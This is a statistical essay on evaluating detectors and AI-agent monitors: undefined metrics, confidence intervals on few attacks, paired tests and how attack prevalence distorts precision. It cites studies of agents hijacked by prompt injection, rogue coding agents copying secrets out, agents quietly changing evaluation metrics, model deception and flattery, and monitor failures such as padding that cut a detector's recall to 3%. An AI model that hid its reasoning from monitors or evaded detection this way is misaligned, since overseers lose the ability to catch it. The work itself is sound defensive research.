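Lewis-Lim and colleagues calculate their score by multiplying an adjusted true positive rate by the geometric mean of two true negative rates. One of these comes from responses to questions without the cue, and the other from responses where the cue was present but the model did not give the cued answer. If the model gives the cued answer every time, there are no responses of the second kind and that rate is 0/0. They treat an undefined true negative rate as 1, so the geometric mean depends only on the other rate.

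Suppose the true positive rate is 0.80 and the true negative rate without the cue is 0.81. Setting the missing rate to 1 gives a score of 0.80 × √(0.81 × 1), or 0.72. Using the measured rate alone would give 0.80 × 0.81, or 0.65. If the missing rate had really been 0.49, the score would have been 0.50. Since no rate can exceed 1, the convention never understates a score, and it benefits models that follow the cue every time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues average the score over many questions, so the effect on the average depends on how many questions have an empty group.

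One paper had a trained model with no eligible questions for one type of cue, and it left that point off the plot rather than filling in a score.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. The researchers had a model sort medical cases and athletes into many classes, and their chart of precision by class shows a question mark for any class the model predicted fewer than three times. They call these precisions undefined, although one or two predictions do give a value (0, 0.5 or 1), which is unreliable. The question mark prevents a class that the model predicted once, correctly, from appearing with a precision of 100%, but readers cannot tell whether the model predicted the class twice or never.

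Bürger and colleagues apply similar rules to their main result, a score from 0 to 1. The score compares how often the reasoning acknowledges that an attribute influenced the answer with the minimum share of answers the attribute must have influenced. They declare the score undefined if the attribute raises the probability of the answer by 8 percentage points or less. They print the number of qualifying cases beside each score and withhold any score that could be computed in fewer than 90% of bootstrap resamples.

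Their data also show how substituting a number would have hidden an undefined result. In a thyroid diagnosis task, the score for the patient's sex was close to zero, which means that the model's reasoning almost never acknowledged the influence of the patient's sex. In a task where the prompt hinted at an answer, one version of the score was undefined for the same model. Entering 0 would have made this result look like the failure on the thyroid task, and entering 1 would have made it look like perfect monitoring.

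### Rankings and the case for a fixed convention

If an evaluator tests every detector on the same events and passes the same list of classes, an undefined recall cannot change the detectors' ranking by macro recall, because the substitute adds the same amount to each score. The substitute can distort rankings when the test sets differ, as in months A and B, or when the metric's denominator depends on the detector, as it does for precision. For example, the rule that labels every session benign has undefined precision for the suspicious and malicious classes in month A, so its macro precision depends heavily on the convention for undefined values.

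| Undefined precision | Detector, month A | Rule that labels everything benign, month A |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as 0 | 0.449 | 0.333 |
| Counted as 1 | 0.449 | 0.999 |
| Left out | 0.449 | 0.998 |

Only the first convention ranks the detector above a rule that finds nothing.

There are still good reasons for a fixed convention. It keeps a program that runs hundreds of tests from crashing at the first empty class, and it prevents one NaN from turning a whole sum into NaN. If every row of a table follows the same rule, readers can at least compare the rows, whereas skipping undefined folds can remove different folds for different detectors. Forman and Scholz also defend zero for F1 because F1 approaches zero near the points where precision or recall becomes undefined.

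That argument does not carry over to recall in a month without attacks, where the data support 0 no more than 0.9. Reporting 0 ensures that an untested class never helps a detector's score, but a macro recall of 0.497 in month B would send engineers looking for a fault that may not exist. After a few such months, they might stop taking low scores seriously. It makes more sense to use a fixed number inside the program, where a calculation needs one, and to show recall as undefined in the results that people read.

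For month B, those results could look like this:

| Class | Correct / class support | Recall | Correct / times label used | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 9,892/9,992 | 0.990 | 9,892/9,895 | 0.9997 |
| Suspicious | 4/8 | 0.500 | 4/84 | 0.048 |
| Malicious | 0/0 | Undefined | 0/21 | 0 (no malicious sessions in test) |

In scikit-learn, the evaluator can get these figures by calling *precision_recall_fscore_support* with the full list of classes, *zero_division* set to NaN and no averaging. The function then returns each class's metrics and class support. If the evaluator requests an average, the function returns no class supports, so the zero that would reveal the empty class is missing. An evaluator who still needs a single figure for month B can report macro recall as "undefined; 0.745 over the benign and suspicious classes".

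## How much does recall on a few malicious events show?

The detector's recall of 0.75 in month A describes 12 particular attacks. An operator wants to know what share of future attacks the detector will catch, and 12 attacks give only a rough estimate.

Statisticians measure how rough a recall estimate is by treating recall as a binomial proportion. They assume that the detector catches each attack with the same probability r, the true recall, and that catching one attack doesn't change its chance of catching another. The probability of catching exactly k of n attacks is then C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attacks out of n. If the true recall is 0.75, the detector catches exactly 9 of 12 attacks in only 26% of samples. It catches 7 or fewer in 16% of samples and 11 or 12 in another 16%, so the same detector could easily score 0.58 one month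 and 0.92 the next.

### Three intervals for 12 attacks

The textbook confidence interval for a proportion uses the normal distribution. If p is the observed recall and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the interval is

p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 9 of 12, this interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.125, or 0.51 to 0.99. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed, and 12 results are not many. For 11 of 12, the interval runs from 0.76 to 1.07, although recall cannot exceed 1. For 12 of 12, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, which would imply that 12 attacks are enough to prove the detector perfect.

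The interval collapses because the formula estimates the spread from the observed recall, and a sample without misses has no spread. The Wilson interval avoids this by using the spread that each candidate value of r would produce. It keeps every r for which the gap between p and r is at most z√(r(1 − r)/n). Solving for r gives

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial probabilities directly. For 9 of 12 attacks caught, its lower limit is the recall at which a detector would have a 2.5% chance of catching 9 or more. Its upper limit is the recall at which the chance of catching 9 or fewer is 2.5%. If the detector catches every attack, the upper limit is 1.

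| Attacks caught | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 0.51 to 0.99 | 0.47 to 0.91 | 0.43 to 0.95 |
| 11 of 12 | 0.76 to 1.07 | 0.65 to 0.99 | 0.62 to 0.998 |
| 12 of 12 | 1 to 1 | 0.76 to 1 | 0.74 to 1 |

A detector that caught 9 of 12 attacks may miss more than half of all attacks or fewer than one in ten. The *binomtest* function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, calculates both the Wilson and the exact interval, so neither takes more work than the normal approximation.

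### How often the intervals are right

A 95% interval should cover the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 12 attacks and a true recall of 0.9, the binomial formula gives a coverage of only 71% for the normal interval, against 97% for the Wilson interval and 99.6% for the exact one. The normal interval falls short mainly because the detector catches all 12 attacks in 28% of samples, and the interval then runs from 1 to 1, which excludes 0.9.

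Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, compared the same intervals by simulation for a one-in-a-million event. The expected number of events in a sample matters most. For a good detector, the rare event is a miss.

| Expected number of events | Normal coverage | Wilson coverage | Exact coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.0% |
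| 10 | 92.6% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.5% |

(The paper's text gives 85.8% for the normal interval at five expected events.) A detector with a recall of 0.9 misses an average of 1.2 out of twelve attacks, which is well below the smallest case in the table.

The intervals rank differently if the evaluator keeps collecting data until a set number of events has occurred. With a target of five events, Bai and Lam found coverage of 95.7% for the normal interval, 92.5% for Wilson and 95.0% for an exact interval adapted to this kind of sampling. An evaluator who stops a test after the fifth miss should therefore report that stopping rule.

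Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal interval when a language model is tested on fewer than a few hundred examples. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended beyond the possible range and others had zero width. In their simulations, the 95% interval covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, also did badly on small samples.

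They accept that the normal interval works for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions, but argue against using it for smaller ones because nobody can easily tell in advance whether a sample is large enough, and better methods require nothing extra. Bai and Lam view it somewhat more favorably. They prove that its upper limit for a rare event is never far from that of an interval with guaranteed coverage. They also find it reliable in practice if the evaluator samples until about 30 events have occurred, though few tests of detectors contain 30 misses.

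The two groups disagree more about the exact interval. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide and recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. Bai and Lam recommend the exact interval when the stated confidence must be guaranteed, and Wilson otherwise. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every recall between 0 and 1 is equally likely and updates it with the data. For 9 of 12 events detected, it runs from 0.46 to 0.91, almost the same as Wilson's.

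Part of this disagreement comes from how they measure coverage. Bowyer and colleagues average it over true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an average near 95% can hide values where coverage is much lower. With 12 attacks and a true recall of 0.986, the detector misses at least one attack in 16% of samples, and in all of those the Wilson interval lies entirely below 0.986. The Wilson interval's coverage is therefore 84%, compared with 99% for the exact interval. Wilson coverage is worst for very good and very bad detectors, though for a good detector the error makes it look worse than it is. The Wilson interval is fine for describing a result, but when a contract or safety rule promises 95% confidence, the exact interval guarantees that coverage if the attacks are independent.

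### When the detector misses nothing

Suppose the detector catches all 12 attacks. A detector with recall r does this with probability r^12, which is 0.54 for a recall of 0.95 and 0.07 for a recall of 0.8. The lower r is, the more luck a perfect score requires. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the recall at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

r^n = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 12 the bound is 0.78, so a perfect score on 12 attacks is compatible with a detector that misses more than one attack in five. The exact interval in the table starts lower, at 0.74, because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for this kind of error. If the detector catches 11 of 12, the one-sided exact bound falls to 0.66. Solving the same equation for n gives the number of attacks needed to support a chosen recall.

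The rule of three approximates the same bound. After n attacks without a miss, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 3/n. To derive the rule, let m be the miss rate, 1 − r, so that the equation becomes (1 − m)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m is about 3/n. For 12 attacks, the rule gives 0.25 and the exact calculation gives 0.22. For 50 attacks, they give 0.060 and 0.058. The rule is cautious because its bound is always slightly higher than the exact one. It is usually traced to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who wrote for doctors assessing a treatment that had harmed none of its patients so far.

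The rule also works for false alarms. ClawHub's own engine blocked none of 591 benign skills, so its false positive rate on similar skills is probably below 3/591, or about 0.5%.

A test of monitors for AI agents shows how little 50 examples can establish. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates language models that read a software-engineering agent's work and decide whether it contains a choice the user should check. The positives are questionable decisions, such as an undisclosed change to an evaluation metric, rather than attacks. Each of three test sets has 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The study tested three models twice, once with the raw material and once with a graph that organises the evidence. Recall ranged from 46% to 94%, and the false positive rate from 12% to 88%.

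The highest recall was 47 of 50 (exact interval 0.83 to 0.99), from a model that also flagged 42 of the 50 negatives. Even catching all 50 positives, which no monitor did, would have given a lower bound of only 0.94, so this test could not have shown a recall of 0.95. Similarly, a monitor with no false alarms on 50 harmless examples might still flag up to 5.8% of such cases, or about 580 of the 9,980 benign sessions in month A.

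### Two detectors on the same attacks

Suppose a developer tests a new detector on the 12 attacks from month A and it catches 11, where the old one caught 9. The Wilson intervals, 0.65 to 0.99 and 0.47 to 0.91, overlap widely. But comparing the intervals ignores that both detectors were tested on the same attacks. Only the attacks that one detector catches and the other misses help to decide which is better.

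The exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test, uses only these disagreements. If the detectors are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour the old detector as the new one, like a coin toss. Suppose the new detector caught two attacks that the old one missed, and they agreed on the other ten. The probability that two coin tosses come out the same way is 2 × 0.5², so p = 0.5. Suppose instead that the new detector caught all three attacks that the old one missed, but missed one that the old one caught. Three of the four disagreements would then favour the new detector, and p would be 0.625. These are the only two possibilities with scores of 9 and 11, and neither is evidence of a difference.

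| Disagreements, all in favour of one detector | p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

For p to fall below 0.05, the two detectors must disagree on at least six attacks, and if they disagree on exactly six, the same detector must catch all six. The old detector missed only three attacks, so even a detector that caught all 12 would disagree with it on only three. With 12 attacks, a detector can be shown to be worse than another only if it misses at least half of them.

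A p-value of 0.5 does not show that the detectors are equally good, either. Bowyer and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian calculation to report the probability that one system is better. If every recall value was equally likely beforehand, the probability that the new detector has the higher recall is 0.84. This calculation ignores the pairing and depends on the starting assumption, but it may be more useful than the p-value to someone who has to choose between the detectors now. Bowyer and colleagues also offer a paired version, which usually gives narrower intervals because it accounts for the fact that hard examples tend to be hard for both systems.

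The evidence graph that Sun and colleagues proposed raised recall in all nine comparisons (three models on three test sets), but the gains were between one and six examples out of 50. A net gain of five or fewer cannot reach p < 0.05 in the exact paired test, so eight of the nine gains are not significant at that level. The ninth, a gain of six, is significant only if the model still caught every positive it had caught without the graph.

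Nine improvements out of nine are stronger evidence than any one of them. If the comparisons were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, all nine would go the same way with probability 0.004. The comparisons are not fully independent, because the three models were tested on the same examples.

Large differences on large test sets do not need this care. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) compares two configurations of a prompt-injection detector on the same 3,479 malicious texts. If a referral to a human reviewer counts as a catch, the full pipeline caught 1,223 texts that the simpler rule engine missed, and missed 50 that the rule engine caught.

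### Related attacks

All these calculations assume that the attacks are independent, but attackers reuse their material, and test set builders often create dozens of variants from one template. If a detector catches one of these related attacks, it will probably catch the others, so each additional one adds little information.

Effective support measures how much information is left. For groups of equal size m, the usual formula, which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, divides the class support by the design effect

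1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two events from the same group. At ρ = 0 the events are unrelated, and the effective support equals the class support. At ρ = 1 the detector catches all of a group or none of it, and the effective support equals the number of groups.

Suppose the 12 attacks in month A came from 3 campaigns of 4 attacks each, and ρ is 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8, or 3.4, and the 12 attacks count as 12/3.4, or about 3.5. If the detector had caught all 12, the lower bound on its recall would be roughly 0.05^(1/3.5), or 0.43, where 12 independent attacks would have given 0.78. (This is only an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of the recall and not its whole distribution.)

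Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the formula on tests of language models, including GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about equally wide, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which makes 100 problems from 10 templates equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

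The simple formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but it grew by a factor of 3.5. The comparison sample had used up much of a limited pool of templates, which makes scores vary less than the formula predicts. A version of the formula that accounted for the limited pool predicted the growth almost exactly.

A shared origin can matter less than this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 tasks drawn at random. The correlation within a repository was typically below 0.05 and varied between AI systems.

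Effective support therefore depends on the detector as well as on the test set. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared detector configurations on 5,000 texts, two thirds of which consist of another text inside one of five fixed wrappers. The texts form 1,286 groups of related material. Resampling whole groups instead of single texts widened the interval for recall from 3.2 to 5.9 points for the rule engine, but only from 1.5 to 2.0 points for the full pipeline. These changes correspond to design effects of about 3.3 and 1.8 on the same malicious texts.

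Copies can also make the recall itself misleading, and widening the interval does not correct this. On the malicious texts that appear both alone and in a wrapper, the pipeline caught 86% of the plain versions and 98% of the wrapped ones. Every malicious wrapper contains its own sign of attack, such as the words "hidden instruction". Adding wrapped copies therefore raised the overall recall without showing more about how the pipeline handles the original texts.

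With few groups, the evaluator cannot estimate ρ from the test set. Resampling whole groups is a common remedy, but in Qiu's tests the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two repositories and 0% with one repository. The method would also fail for a detector that catches every attack in three campaigns, because every resample would have a recall of 1 and the interval would have no width.

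Qiu instead estimates the correlation from earlier results on similar material and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for single attempts at a problem. The adjustment cannot widen the normal interval for 12 out of 12, because that interval has zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate. It was the only method in their simulations with the right coverage at every sample size, although it had an advantage because they generated the data from the same model. An evaluator with three campaigns and no earlier data has to assume a value for the correlation ρ, and should report the result for more than one value to show how much it depends on that assumption. For the 12 attacks, the effective support is 7.5 if ρ is 0.2 and 3.5 if it is 0.8.

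### One wrong label

Confidence intervals also assume that the labels are right. Suppose a test set has 12 events labelled malicious, but one of them is harmless. A perfect detector flags the 11 real attacks and passes the harmless event, which the evaluator counts as a miss. The one wrong label lowers the detector's measured recall from 11/11 to 11/12, a drop of more than eight percentage points. In a class of 1,200 events, the same mistake would lower recall by less than a tenth of a point.

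The effect on month A's 9/12 would depend on which label was wrong.

| Label error in month A | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| One of the 3 missed attacks was harmless | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| One of the 9 caught attacks was harmless | 8/11 = 0.73 |
| One flagged "benign" session was an attack | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| One unflagged "benign" session was an attack | 9/13 = 0.69 |

If malicious labels are wrong as often as Yang and colleagues found among supposedly malicious skills (34 of 157), two or three of 12 would be wrong.

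Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found an error in the other direction. They read eight randomly chosen texts from the 143 false alarms that their pipeline raised and the rule engine did not. Four were ordinary requests, such as how to repair a cracked pipe. One was wrongly labeled benign, since it asked for software to hijack a vehicle's control system and ended in a string of adversarial text. Another asked for sexually explicit fiction, which the test set's labels do not cover.

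Correcting the one clear error would add a caught attack to the malicious class. In their data, this would raise recall from 3,297/3,479 to 3,298/3,480, a change of less than 0.002 percentage points. In month A, it would raise recall from 0.75 to 0.77.

They point out that so few texts cannot give an error rate. For 1 wrong label in 8, the exact confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 53%. An audit of false alarms can also find only the mislabelled attacks that the detector caught. Correcting those labels raises the detector's recall, but the audit leaves out any mislabelled attacks that the detector missed.

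Attacks that the detector missed and the reviewers labeled benign can distort the estimate far more, because the benign class is so large. In month A, the reviewers and the detector both labeled 9,880 sessions benign. If one in every thousand of these was actually an attack, there would be about ten more missed attacks, and the detector's true recall for the month would be 9/22, or 0.41. That is below the lower limit of both the Wilson and the exact interval for 9 of 12.

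## Why does precision depend on the mix of the test set?

Adding benign sessions to a test set leaves recall unchanged but lowers precision, because it adds false alarms. A detector can therefore have high precision on a test set that is half attacks and low precision in deployment, where attacks are rare, even if its recall and false positive rate are the same in both.

Suppose a detector with recall R and false positive rate F handles N events, and the prevalence of attacks is π. There are πN attacks, and it flags πNR of them. There are (1 − π)N other events, and it flags (1 − π)NF of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the total, and N cancels out:

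precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In month A, the share of attacks π is 0.0012, recall R is 0.75 and the false positive rate F is 0.0021. True alerts make up 0.0009 of all sessions and false alerts 0.0021, so precision is 0.0009/0.0030, or 0.30, the same as 9/30. If only one session in 10,000 were an attack, with R and F unchanged, true alerts would fall to 0.000075 of all sessions while false alerts stayed almost the same, and precision would be about 0.03.

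| Prevalence of attacks | Precision of month A's detector | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.975 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| 0.12% (month A) | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 28 |

The ratio of true alerts to false alerts is R/F times the ratio of attacks to other events. For this detector R/F is 357, so half its alerts are true when there is one attack for every 357 other events, a prevalence of 0.28%. Well below that prevalence, precision falls almost in proportion to prevalence.

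### The base-rate fallacy

When attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can make most alerts false. Judging a detector by its error rates without considering how rare attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) credits Stefan Axelsson with describing, in 2000, how this fallacy affects intrusion detection.

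Arp and colleagues give an example with one attack for every 100 benign events. A detector that catches 99% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 1% still raises 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Ignoring how rare attacks are when judging a detector is called the base-rate fallacy. They found it in 10% of the 30 security papers they reviewed, and 77% of the authors who answered their survey said it occurs frequently in the field.

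They recommend precision and recall for rare events, but warn that both can mislead if the test set contains too many attacks. In that case they prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). But MCC also depends on prevalence, so a report that uses it still needs to state the prevalence. With month A's recall and false positive rate, MCC is 0.77 on a balanced test set, 0.47 in month A and 0.16 at a prevalence of 0.01%.

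### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations of detectors that use the record of an agent's tool calls to detect whether planted instructions have taken control of the agent. In the test sets that contained both classes, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or other anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a threshold-independent measure, and six included no test on data from a second benchmark or source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some detectors.

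They then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. The test pool has 831 attacked sessions and 825 others. One detector is a logistic regression that uses the tools an agent called and features such as session length. The researchers set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test pool, it had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192.

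This detector's precision on the test pool is about 80% because half the pool is attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, it would be 0.4%. A neural network that takes the sequence of tool calls as input ranked the sessions better, with an AUROC of 0.936. Its precision would be about 24% at a 2% attack rate, but it detected only 68% of the attacks in the test.

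Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves the user's request. With this prompt, the open model Llama 3.3 70B flagged 90.0% of the compromised runs and 17.3% of the benign ones in recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark. Its precision was 0.97 because 85% of those runs were compromised. With the same flag rates, its precision would be 0.096 if 2% of the runs were compromised.

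With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, the same prompt flagged only 3.8% of AgentDojo's benign runs but 31.3% of AgentDrift's negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift. The difference comes almost entirely from the false positive rate, which depends on what kind of harmless events the test set contains.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a benign event that resembles an attack, such as an administrator's script that deletes old files. In AgentDrift's test pool, 225 of the 825 negatives are hard. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of them, compared with 11.8% of the ordinary benign sessions. Abbasi and colleagues calculated its precision at a 2% attack rate with three different sets of negatives:

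| Negatives in the test | False positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benign sessions only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| The test pool's mix, 27% hard | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

Changing only the negatives changed precision by a factor of three. The overall false positive rate is an average of the rates for each kind of negative, weighted by how common each kind is. If an evaluator reports these rates separately, an operator can calculate the average for their own traffic.

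The suspicious sessions in month A have a similar effect, since they count as negatives when malicious is the target class. The detector labelled 20 of 9,980 benign sessions malicious (0.2%) and 1 of 8 suspicious ones (12.5%). If suspicious sessions made up 5% of the non-malicious traffic and both rates held, the false positive rate would rise from 0.21% to 0.82%, and precision at month A's prevalence would fall from 0.30 to 0.10. Eight sessions are too few to make this a forecast, but the calculation shows that a small group of difficult events can produce most of the false alarms.

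A test set with no hard negatives overstates precision, and one with a larger share of them than occurs in practice understates it. Collecting extra hard negatives is still worthwhile, because otherwise there are too few to measure the detector's false positive rate on them. The evaluator can then weight them by their real frequency when calculating precision.

AUROC does not depend on prevalence, but it does depend on the kinds of negatives in the test set. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the logistic regression on AgentDrift and tested it on AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.473, no better than chance. After they added 4,987 unsuccessful attacks to the negatives, it rose to 0.626. The detector was no better at separating hijacked runs from benign ones, but it gave unsuccessful attacks lower scores than benign runs, so they were easier to separate from hijacked runs.

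### Reweighting instead of discarding attacks

An evaluator whose test pool is half attacks can estimate precision at a 2% attack rate in two ways. The first is to discard attacks until they make up only 2% of the pool, which leaves about 17 of the 831 attacks alongside the 825 negatives. The second, called reweighting, is to keep all the events, measure recall and the false positive rate, and calculate precision from those two rates and the 2% attack rate.

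Discarding attacks and reweighting both estimate the same number, but reweighting uses all the data. An earlier version of the hijacked-agent study discarded attacks, and its interval for the logistic regression at 2% was 2.46 times wider than the one from reweighting.

Reweighting assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when prevalence changes. This assumption can fail if the attackers or the agents' tasks also change. In one experiment, Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that carried each attack. The recall of the logistic regression fell from 0.771 to 0.033, which would reduce its precision at 2% prevalence from 0.076 to less than 0.004. They did not test whether the padded attacks would still hijack an agent. In another experiment, they hid the names of all the tools, as if the agents had switched to new ones, and the false positive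 rate rose from 0.192 to 0.657. A confidence interval calculated from the original pool does not account for either change.

### Precision at someone else's prevalence

The same formula can be applied to results from other studies. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on coding agents that sometimes go rogue, for example by copying secrets to an outside server. The best monitor, the language model GPT-4.1-mini, caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. The paper calculates a precision of 0.60 for a rogue rate of 8.1%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be 0.017 at a rogue rate of 0.1%.

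Of the 7,935 runs in the test corpus used by Felicia and colleagues, 8.1% are rogue. They describe this rate as realistic and cautious because other studies report higher failure rates for agents, such as 23.9% in the ToolEmu study. An operator whose agents rarely go rogue should not expect six alerts in ten to be correct.

The 0.60 precision estimate is also uncertain, despite the size of the corpus. Felicia and colleagues measured recall and the false-positive rate on a separate set of 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, and the 5.6% false-positive rate comes from six false alarms. The exact confidence interval for 6 of 108 is 2.1% to 11.7%. Even if recall is exactly 95.4%, precision at an 8.1% rogue rate could be between 0.42 and 0.80. The monitor may also flag negatives less often in the larger corpus, because most of them are independent benign runs, whereas each clean run in the separate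 set has the same task as a rogue one.

F1 also depends on prevalence, because it is calculated from precision and recall. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines public datasets into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign agent skills. A program that labels every skill malicious has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.771 on this benchmark, so its F1 is 0.870. If 1% of the skills were malicious, its F1 would be 0.02.

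Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting macro F1, on which the program that labels every skill malicious scores only 0.435. They also report the false positive rate, which was high for their best learned detector on skills from sources absent from its training data. It caught 802 of 839 malicious skills from those sources but also flagged 340 of 545 benign ones.

Its precision on those sources is 0.70, but an alert multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by R/F, which is only 1.5. In a registry where 1% of skills are malicious, its precision would be 0.015, hardly better than the 0.01 expected from picking skills at random.

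### How many alerts and how many benign events?

Precision measured directly on a test set is unreliable when there are few alerts. In month A, 9 of 30 alerts were correct, so precision was 0.30, with an exact interval from 0.15 to 0.49. A detector that raised only three alerts, all correct, would have a precision of 1.0, with an interval from 0.29 to 1.

Calculating precision for another prevalence requires estimates of recall and the false positive rate, and error in the false positive rate is usually the bigger problem. Month A's recall has an interval of 0.43 to 0.95. At a prevalence of 0.01%, these limits give precisions of 0.02 and 0.04, so nearly all alerts would be false either way. An error in the false positive rate can change precision far more when that rate is very low.

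Suppose a detector with a recall of 0.75 raises no false alarms on 500 benign sessions. By the rule of three, its false positive rate may be as high as 0.6%. At month A's prevalence, its precision could be anywhere from 0.13 to 1. To show that at least half its alerts would be true, the evaluator would need about 3,300 benign sessions without a false alarm, or about 40,000 at a prevalence of 0.01%.

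Abbasi and colleagues handled this problem well. One of their detectors, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, flagged none of AgentDrift's 825 negatives, so its precision at a 2% attack rate was 1.000. They also report a lower bound of 0.771, calculated from the highest plausible false positive rate, about 0.4%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the same false positive rate would lower the bound to about 0.15.

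Even this bound applies only to sessions like those in the test. The classifier had largely learned the templates that AgentDrift used to generate the sessions. At the same threshold, it flagged nothing on AgentDojo, so its recall there was zero and its precision was undefined.

A high precision target is much easier to meet when malicious events are common. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to sort alerts from Windows computers for a security team. The team's analysts were comfortable prioritising alerts labelled malicious if 99% of those labels were right, and automatically closing alerts labelled benign if 98% were right. On the test data, the model's precision for malicious alerts was 98.9%, with a recall of 53.0%.

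Judging by the accuracy and recall that Khanna and colleagues report for 1,000 alerts, about 61% of the alerts were malicious. At that prevalence, the model can reach 98.9% precision with a false positive rate of about 0.9%. If only 1% of the events were malicious, the same rates would give 37% precision. The model only has to sort events that another program has already flagged, so this is not a flaw in it. But to demonstrate 99% precision on unfiltered traffic like month A's, a team would need about 330,000 benign events without a false alarm, assuming 75% recall.

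Precision can change on new data even when it was measured on many examples. Khanna and colleagues chose their thresholds on 59,162 alerts from two weeks and tested them on 42,686 alerts from another week. Precision for the benign label fell from 98.0% to 90.8%, so the share of automatically closed alerts that were actually malicious rose from one in 50 to about one in 11. The researchers attribute the fall to the model's lower accuracy on the test data and recommend regular monitoring and recalibration.

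Some evaluators avoid the effect of prevalence by fixing the false positive rate and reporting recall. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, for monitors meant to detect deception, flattery and other misbehaviour in conversations with language models. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations. A standard safety classifier caught 38.8% of the failures on average over seven test sets. Adding a detector of unusual conversations raised average recall to 44.8%.

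One percent of 2,160 conversations is about 22, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be between 0.6% and 1.5%. A threshold set for a 0.1% rate would depend on only two conversations. More importantly, the 1% rate applies only to conversations like those 2,160. When Feng and colleagues had safe conversations translated into Swahili, the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of them, while the safety classifier alone flagged none.

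If 1% of safe conversations were in Swahili, the combined monitor's false positive rate would nearly double, to 2.0%, and its precision at low prevalence would halve. Feng and colleagues reduced the Swahili false positive rate to 7.6%, with no loss of recall, by adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data that define what is normal. They could do this because they knew which harmless group was raising the false positive rate.

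### AUROC with few attacks

With 10 attacks and 10,000 benign events, AUROC is calculated from 100,000 pairs. These provide less information than 100,000 independent pairs would, because each attack appears in 10,000 of them.

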